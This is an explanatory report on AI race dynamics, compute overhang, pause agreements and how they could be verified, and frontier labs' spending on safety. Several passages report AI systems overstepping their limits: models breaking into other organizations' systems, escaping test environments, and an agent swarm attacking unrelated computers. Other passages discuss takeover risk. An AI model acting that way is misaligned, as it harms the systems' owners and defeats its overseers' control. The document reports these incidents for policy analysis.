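The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The term k(F) × growth of F is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. More safety knowledge reduces both. One extra year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, because it multiplies it by e^(−1.03), or 0.36.

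Slowing down therefore lets the companies learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also keeps them at that level for longer, which adds risk. With Gan's numbers, slowing down lowers the overall risk. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent.

The companies also compete for a commercial prize. If T is the month in which a company finishes the takeoff, its chance of winning is:

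chance of winning = e^(−κT) / (sum of e^(−κT) for all three companies)

The constant κ sets how much an early arrival helps. Gan uses 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company with a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other would win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. Unless a catastrophe destroys all of the industry's value, the winner gets half of it as a prize and all the companies share the other half equally.

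### What more computing does to the timetable

Gan derives a formula for the arrival date, which with the baseline numbers becomes:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

T is in months and x is the research share in percent. If a company cuts its share from 50 to 25 percent, the right side rises from 2.83 to 3.59 and the company arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only four months because computing capacity keeps growing in the meantime.

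The same equations show how data centers affect the timetable. With the other inputs fixed, a company that started with twice as much computing would arrive after about 14.4 months, and one whose computing doubled every nine months instead of every six would arrive after about 20.7 months. Gan doesn't report these two figures, but they follow from the equations.

The pace of research depends only on the product of K and x, so a company that doubled its computing and halved its research share would still take 18 months. In this model, a company with new data centers could use all the added capacity to serve customers, and it speeds up research only if competition makes that worthwhile.

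### Why the companies race

If the three companies set one research share to maximize their joint value, which Gan calls a common rule, they would choose 0.06 percent. The takeoff would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent. Each company would be better off under the rule than in a race, but each would also gain by breaking it.

If all three companies waited one month longer than they do when racing, H would fall by 0.083, enough to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. The extra month would cost the industry as a whole only 0.25 percent of its value, because future profits are worth slightly less than present ones. The prize doesn't affect the industry's decision, because one of the three will win it anyway.

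A single company has much less reason to delay on its own. Besides the 0.25 percent, it loses about 2.5 percent of its expected value because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. Its delay also reduces the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three would. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would lower H by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

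Each company bears only part of the risk it adds. A catastrophe would wipe out all three companies, but each company counts only its own loss, a third of the total, when deciding how fast to go. Neither the racing companies nor the common rule accounts for harm to anyone outside the industry.

The table separates the two reasons for racing. The 37-month figure comes from the arrival formula, and the other results are Gan's.

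| How the companies decide | Cut in H needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the full harm of its own speed | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| They decide separately, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
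| They follow a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already count the full harm of their speed, removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent. Neither percentage alone is a fair measure, because the contest and the harm companies ignore multiply each other's effects. The average of the two percentages is 65 percent.

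A research share of 0.06 percent is not a realistic policy. But even if the common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best version would have the companies take 30 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 47 percent. More competitors would shorten the race. Two racing companies would take almost 28 months, while four or five would put every chip they could into research and finish in under 15.

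### Slowing down alone

Suppose one company cuts its research share to 0.06 percent and the others can respond. They slow down a little, cutting their research shares from 50 to 35 percent, and finish in about 20 months by the arrival formula. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is only 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. The first company would finish four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent.

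More moderate restraint has the same problem. If the company cut its share to 10 percent, its rivals would cut theirs only to 46 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 68 percent. If all three companies cut their shares to 10 percent, the probability would be 52 percent.

A promise by all three wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each could still improve its odds by speeding up. Gan finds one arrangement that needs no limit on speed. If every company immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. In practice, companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

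### How reliable are the figures?

Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, and they shouldn't be read as a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Gan sets how fast safety research works using the same example's estimate that a strict system of safety reviews would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and companies wouldn't slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

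The strength of the contest, κ, is also based on an assumption. Gan assumed that racing companies use half their computing for capability research, then chose the κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make companies use this much, but not whether competition is the reason they do. The 50 percent figure is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been using about half or more of their computing for R&D.

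Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule would then reduce that chance to 3.8 percent, with a research share of 0.72 percent and a takeoff of about 48 months by the arrival formula. The contest would explain an average of 44 percent of the gap in risk, instead of 65 percent. Companies that raced would still move much faster than they would under their best joint choice.

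Below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed research share, because the companies would have so little to fear that they would want to spend more than half their computing on research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for the model should be somewhat higher, but some researchers would probably still put it below 11.8 percent.

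The fit also fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. A takeoff that short is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months. Competition still matters in these cases. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the companies race even harder and put 95 percent of their computing into research.

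The 69-month figure depends on computing capacity doubling every six months for almost six years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity has been growing at about that rate, but the supply of new chips doubles only every nine months, and the companies can't outpace it for that long. With the same research share, a nine-month doubling time would lengthen the 69 months to about 93, although the companies would then probably choose a different share.

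The model also has each company choose one research share for the whole takeoff, with no chance to change it when a rival pulls ahead or an AI system misbehaves. It leaves out any danger after the takeoff and any money from customers before the takeoff ends, although that money currently pays for much of the computing.

### What an expected jump changes

Gan's model can separate the two effects of a jump. If companies expected an early arrival to count for twice as much in the contest, because the winner's AI would be so far ahead, they would race as fast as they could. If instead the hazard at every stage were twice as high, each month of delay would prevent twice as much danger, so they would slow down considerably.

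| Expected change | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early counts twice as much | 14.6 months | 81% |
| The hazard doubles | About 31 months | About 70% |
| Both | About 19 months | About 93% |

The two results with a doubled hazard are rough estimates based on Gan's conditions and published figures; Gan does not report them. When both effects double, they nearly cancel out, so the companies go almost as fast as before even though the danger is much greater. Fear of a jump slows a race only if the danger grows faster than the prize, and even then the companies go much faster than they would if they chose a pace together.

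Developers may also disagree about whether an expected jump gives them more reason to speed up or to slow down. A company that thinks its safety methods are better than average will expect less danger from its own models, and it may conclude that going faster is safer than letting a rival win.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which develop leading models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether the models hack into other systems.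 An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the results.

The clause about hacking was a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models got out of their test environments.

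The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start." The accord's text leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

It originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

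| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping its commitments |

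The auditors have no deadline. Nothing on the list limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Gan finds that the accord would not slow a race. Each company would gain as much as before from speeding up.

The accord could still make the race safer by increasing safety research. If every company in the model raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The companies would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75 percent, since greater safety makes speed less dangerous. With the same safety share and a common rule, the probability would be 4 percent. But the accord doesn't require companies to spend any particular amount on safety.

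Audits might also help by showing companies some of each other's internal progress, an effect that Gan's model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with pauses, companies find it easier to hold back when they can see this progress. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish what outside auditors find.

### What company leaders say

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both were talking about stopping only if their rivals did.

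In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

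Amodei had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Expecting faster progress had made him want to slow down, but he did not propose that Anthropic slow down alone. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the pace of progress would require coordination between companies, some of it with government support, and eventually between countries.

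Anthropic's choice fits these models. A company loses little of its lead by letting in evaluators, and doing so helps rivals check whether it is keeping its promises. It would lose much more by cutting research on its own and, if Gan is roughly right, would achieve only about a quarter of what a common rule could.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slower pace. The executives' support is weak evidence that any of them would accept a loss for safety, because a common slowdown would protect each company from its rivals. Even an executive who cared only about profit might favor it.

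Critics pointed out that some companies would benefit more than others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Gan's model can't show whether a common rule would favor the leader, because its three companies start from equal positions.

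In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in November that a leading company's lead speeds up the whole field. He believes that such a company can also pull the others toward safer practices, because job candidates and customers start to demand them. He proposed laws that would include limits on speed, to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Such laws would be much closer to Gan's common rule than the accord is.

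Amodei still thinks a complete stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. A US speed limit would not bind those states, and Gan's model of competing companies omits foreign rivals.

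## Would a pause while construction continues lead to a larger jump afterwards?

A pause while construction continues would probably lead to a larger jump, measured from the last model before the pause. If companies stopped training stronger models for two years but kept building data centers, the first new model could be about as far ahead of its predecessor as Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of its own. It would probably still be weaker than the models those companies would have had by then without a pause. But progress after the pause would be faster, which would leave people less time to react to each new model.

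Researchers call the computing capacity that builds up during a pause, and could speed up progress once it ends, a compute overhang.

### How large the overhang could be

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the world's total capacity keeps growing at that rate, then over a two-year pause it grows by a factor of:

2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3

A company whose last run before the pause used 10²⁷ FLOP could then use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for its next run, without taking a larger share of the world's chips or training for longer. That is slightly more than 100 days of training on all of Colossus 2 as it is now.

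A training run 6.3 times larger would make the time horizon about 2.3 times longer, based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of the returns to training compute. That equals about eight months of progress at the 2019 to 2025 pace, or 10 points on the ECI. Two years of ordinary progress would have added 28 points.

This calculation assumes that nobody finds better algorithms during the pause. If companies stopped only their large training runs and kept doing research, the same estimates give a time horizon five times longer, equal to about 16 months of progress or 19 points. Much of that gain could arrive in a single release. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, warns that temporarily banning large runs without restricting work on algorithms and hardware could lead to "extraordinarily fast progress" when the ban ends.

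The sixfold figure could be too low or too high. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the world, and at that rate their capacity would grow 16-fold in two years. But no single site will grow sixfold by then. At the end of 2028, even Hyperion should have only about twice the capacity that Colossus 2 has today, so a training run six times larger would have to use several sites or a larger share of a company's chips.

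It is also unclear how quickly a developer could turn the extra chips into better models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a company that resumes larger runs would catch up to where it would have been, or only return to its old rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases of catching up in other fields and found none. That is some reason to doubt that AI developers would catch up, though few other technologies improve so directly from running a known process on more hardware.

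### What would make the overhang less dangerous

A pause might lead companies to buy fewer chips. If the world's capacity grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it would only slightly more than double in two years. That would require investors to be paying for chips mainly because they expect better models, but Anthropic's existing models already bring in several times what it spends on computing to serve customers. A gigawatt site also takes about two years to build, so most sites that would open during a two-year pause are already under construction. A five-year pause could reduce investment much more.

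Companies could also use the new chips to serve customers during a pause. That would remove the overhang only if they stayed unwilling to move the chips back to training afterwards, which is doubtful if their rivals are hurrying to train the next model. Anthropic's largest run probably took only about a fifth of its chips, so it could do a much larger run without abandoning its customers.

Even a large overhang may not cancel the benefit of a pause, because safety researchers can keep working during it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that the extra time is the direct effect of a pause and the faster rebound is a side effect. People shouldn't assume the side effect outweighs the direct effect without examining the details.

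Gan's model of competing companies, from the previous section, gives a rough idea of the sizes. If computing doubles every nine months, the takeoff in that model lasts about 20.7 months. After a two-year pause, the companies would start it with 6.3 times as much computing and finish in about 10.2 months. The pause and the takeoff together would last 34 months, so a 24-month pause would gain about 13.5 months. (Gan doesn't report these figures, but they follow from the equations.)

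However, researchers would lose time with the strongest models. The second half of the rise in capability would take about two months instead of nearly four. So the reply about safety research holds only if what researchers learn from weaker models during the pause also works on stronger ones afterwards. Amodei now thinks it could work.

Governments could also lift the limits gradually. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that the fast rebound the essay describes would happen only if every limit were removed at once, which nobody was proposing. But gradual lifting works only if the limits last long enough to be phased out. *We're not ready* says a pause could end because companies find a loophole or people decide its supporters had "cried wolf."

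### How long could two countries keep a pause going?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that don't trust each other. One is six months ahead of the other in AI. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, while their computing capacity doubles every six months.

If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer of them left to copy as it gets closer.

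After two years the follower has 16 times as much computing power, which makes its own research four times as fast. Copying doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by about half, from 12 months to 5.74 months. The leader appears to be as far ahead as before, but it has much less time to discover a secret advance and restart its program.

Gan then asks whether monitoring could make cheating unattractive. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. A country that inspectors catch in time ends up in the race. If they make m findings a month on average and the other country has w months to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if:

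m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)) / w = 0.383 / w

With 12 months to respond, a 32 percent chance of catching a country that cheats is enough to cancel its average gain from cheating. It gets 1 if caught and 3.2 if not, which averages about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

Monitoring at level m costs each country 27 × m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This limits m to 0.056 a month, which is enough only if the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the monitoring needed costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

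| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation can't start |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Cooperation can't start |

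Matched safety research helps because it makes the agreement safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. With cheaper monitoring, month 31.8 is the end of the range the game covers. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a secret advance to succeed before the scheduled restart.

Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the 12 months that the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that computing doubles every six months. If it doubled every nine months, in line with the growth in chip supply, the date would move from month 18.9 to about month 27, according to a rough calculation from the same equations. Slower construction would therefore make an agreement easier to keep.

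The dates depend heavily on the payoffs. When Gan replaced the risks in the game with the much higher ones from the takeoff model, cooperation could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The general result, that growing computing capacity leaves less time to respond, is much more reliable than any of the dates.

In the model, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent if the first to finish the takeoff can end the danger from the other. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause lowers the probability only from 99 percent to 79 percent, so most of the benefit depends on the first country being able to end that danger. The model may understate the danger of an overhang, because it treats a given step up in capability as adding the same risk whether it takes a year or a week, except that a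 slower step leaves more time for safety research.

### What the proposals limit

A pause on building data centers would prevent most of the overhang. People often support such a pause for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as electricity bills, land use or air pollution. Those concerns lead to different rules. A town such as Lordstown, Ohio, can protect its own land by banning new data centers, but the chips can go elsewhere. A limit meant to protect the power grid could end once there is enough electricity, whether or not safety research has advanced.

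Limiting power wouldn't stop computing capacity from growing either. Computing per megawatt at the largest sites has risen about 1.4-fold a year, so companies could roughly double their capacity in two years by replacing old chips, without using more electricity.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the size of training runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to current AI. Without the research restrictions, better algorithms would accumulate along with the chips and add to the overhang.

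In his November 2026 interview with Patel, Paul Christiano argued that companies should first pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if their models behaved dangerously. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the pause should last until alignment is ready as well. If construction continued during the pause, researchers would have far more chips for experiments when they resumed.

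Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to a November 2026 article in Reason, the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

| What a proposal limits | Example | What could build up during the pause |
|---|---|---|
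| Data center construction | Lordstown's ban | Better algorithms, and newer chips at existing sites |
| Size of training runs | Scher and colleagues | Chips, and also algorithms if research continues |
| Research | Christiano's proposal | Chips |
| Capability | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Plan A | Chips, and algorithms that nobody may use yet |

### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed of these proposals. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reached the level of the best human experts.

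According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the pause couldn't last indefinitely because arms control agreements often collapse after a few years or decades, a country might have hidden some chips, and better technology would eventually let small groups train dangerous models. The plan therefore uses the pause to have expert-level AI systems work on alignment under close supervision.

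Plan A would also create a large computing overhang. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that the world's computing would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

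The fivefold estimate is higher than Greenblatt's formula implies. With the same amount of labor, the formula has algorithms improving only 2.8 times as fast when computing increases tenfold. During an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could also run more AI researchers, so the higher figure is plausible.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and would almost certainly be fatal, speeding it up could add little risk. But Davidson points out that a shortage of chips might have prevented the explosion, in which case the agreement would have made it possible by supplying them.

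To deter cheating, the AI Futures Project proposes a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. American data centers would be in places such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in places such as Canada, so each country could destroy the other's if the other cheated. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because the victim of cheating would lose its own data centers too, and the cheating country might already have copied its best model elsewhere.

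He would rather limit chips first and let algorithms improve slowly, because a government that finds this too restrictive can add chips later, but one that has allowed too many would have to destroy hugely valuable equipment. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that limiting computing would be easier to enforce. In the discussion below it, one of the plan's authors defends letting computing grow, because a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips.

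### What inspectors could check

In July 2026, employees of several rival AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that their statement didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. An important use of these tools would be to check whether a country was keeping to a pause.

Countries can use satellite images to check for large data centers without anyone's permission, as Epoch AI does. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods like this, which a country can use alone, from those that require access to a site or special hardware. Nobody can tell from outside whether a building full of chips is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

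With access, inspectors can learn much more. They could count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says they could start doing immediately. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but they require new technology.

Checking what the chips do is harder. One approach is to limit how much data racks of chips can exchange, since pretraining requires exchanging huge amounts, while serving customers mostly means sending text. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sharing one full set of adjustments for a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day. But developers are working on training methods that need much less communication, which could make such a limit less effective. Inspectors could also record the data going in and out of the racks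 and rerun a random sample to check that an approved model produced the results. Companies would worry about exposing trade secrets and customers' data.

Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to check because much of it consists of running a model on tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. An approved data center could generate attempts at the tasks while a smaller, hidden one used them to adjust the model. Research on algorithms would be even harder to check, since researchers can test many ideas on a few chips and satellites couldn't detect the work. A ban on research would therefore depend more on trust than a limit on chips would.

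Hidden chips could undermine any of these agreements. The AI Futures Project estimates that, before Plan A began, China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cited a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Colossus 2 has now, although one of the plan's authors noted that this figure doesn't account for the chance of detection. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It could take less time if it copied better algorithms from legitimate companies, which would have to publish theirs under Plan A.

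## How do infrastructure spending and short forecasts affect spending on safety?

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on AI infrastructure. Commitments this large can make it expensive to hold back a finished model, though less so for a company that can use its chips profitably in other ways. Their effect on safety spending, if any, is much harder to determine. Anthropic has estimated that safety work takes about 6 percent of its R&D compute, but that figure covers a single week in July.

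### What the companies have promised to pay

The $3 trillion is a Bloomberg count, which The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). It includes data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gave an earlier count that left out Oracle. Alphabet accounted for about $900 billion of that earlier total, roughly nine times as much as a year before.

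Much of this money doesn't show up as debt, because a company can leave a lease off its balance sheet until the lease begins. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley found $1.1 trillion in off-balance-sheet data center leases at the same five companies. Together with the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the five had also agreed to buy $1.7 trillion of chips and other goods. These sums probably overlap with Bloomberg's, so adding them to the $3 trillion would probably count some money twice.

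The companies have also raised their plans for capital spending in 2026. Between February (Angelo, 2026) and October (Fortune), Amazon's plan rose from $200 billion to about $220 billion, Alphabet's from nearly $185 billion to up to $205 billion, and Meta's from up to $135 billion to up to $145 billion. Fortune also reported that Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion. The four companies together spent about $410 billion in 2025.

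Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, which means their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. A company in this position has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building. The Next Web's earlier article listed Alphabet and Amazon, not Alphabet and Meta, as the companies with negative free cash flow.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, so their commitments are largely contracts with the companies that own the data centers. Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

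### What a delay costs

A company owes a fixed payment whether or not it releases a model, so the payment alone is no reason to hurry. The payment matters because the company can't avoid it by waiting.

Suppose a developer rents a data center for $1.25 billion a month to serve its next model. Anthropic pays SpaceX that much for its share of the Colossus sites, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The developer expects the new model to bring in $2 billion a month, and its existing model could bring in $1.5 billion a month on the same chips. (Both revenue figures are invented.) The developer then delays the new model's release by three months for more safety work.

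| What happens to the site during the delay | Revenue lost | Rent saved | Revenue from the existing model | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops renting it | $6 billion | $3.75 billion | 0 | $2.25 billion |
| The rent is fixed and the chips sit idle | $6 billion | 0 | 0 | $6 billion |
| The rent is fixed and the chips serve the existing model | $6 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

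Fixed rent makes the delay nearly three times as expensive if the chips sit idle. If customers want more of the existing model, the developer can use the chips to serve it and loses only the difference between what the two models earn.

The example leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during the delay and don't come back. If the developer permanently lost a tenth of the new model's revenue this way, the loss would exceed the $1.5 billion within eight months of release. For a company with enough customers to fill its chips, competition may therefore be a stronger reason than rent to hurry.

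Some payments are less fixed than they look. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs until May 2029, but InterCapital reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would save nothing by giving notice at the start of a three-month delay, but it could save money during a longer one. Its agreement to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years is a much longer commitment.

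### Who can afford to wait

Anthropic could probably afford a delay of a few months. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, about twice what it spent on compute (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). But its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so revenue from existing models would have to keep growing quickly during a delay to cover it.

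The company also sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press. If all of that went to Anthropic, it would cover two years of compute at the third-quarter rate, or a little under one year if the bill keeps growing fourfold.

Public shareholders have almost no say in how Anthropic uses the money. As Fortune reported in October, a trust whose trustees cannot directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Investors therefore couldn't vote to force an early release, but they could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later.

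OpenAI probably has less room to slow down for safety. Its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, well below the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026. It needs either very fast growth or new money from investors, and a delayed model could hurt its chances of both.

Google and Meta can rely on their other businesses if a model is late. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to other companies, and Meta used about half of its own to recommend posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. SpaceX has gone further by renting out all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. It can earn up to $15 billion a year from Anthropic, regardless of when its own next model is ready. Negative free cash flow weakens this protection at Alphabet and Meta, but they would still earn advertising revenue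 during a delay.

A company could also slow its research for longer without leaving chips idle. In a hypothetical example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a developer cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute and uses 51 percent to serve customers. The plan depends on finding enough customers at a good price, which seemed likely in 2026 because the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent as supplies ran short.

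Amodei has argued that Anthropic already makes expensive choices for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's criticisms included Anthropic's $500 billion in compute deals and its decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei called the deals ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. His examples of expensive safety choices included delaying Mythos and very strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had cost the company a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

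### How much goes to safety

Anthropic's 6 percent figure is for July 13 to 20, 2026. The company published it that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the figure excludes work that improves both safety and capability. It also excludes the computing for classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research often needs much less computing than training a leading model, so a team can do a lot of it with a small share of the chips.

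News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-led research, while IT之家 describes it as the share of AI-led research that was about safety. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI-led research is about twice its share of Anthropic's research overall.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of its spending on safety compute. At least two-thirds of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 was for R&D. If safety took 6 percent of that R&D compute throughout the period, it received about $360 million of computing, or about $710 million a year. That is about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute, slightly below the 5 percent assumed in Gan's model of competing companies. The estimate excludes salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety research.

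A company can spend much more on safety while giving it a smaller share of its budget. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If 10 percent of that had gone to safety (an invented figure), the total would have been $410 million. If R&D compute spending then grew to about $11.6 billion and safety's share fell to 6 percent, safety spending would still rise by 70 percent. The total matters most to people who care about how much safety research gets done. The share matters more if safety research has to keep up with capability research, as it does in Gan's model.

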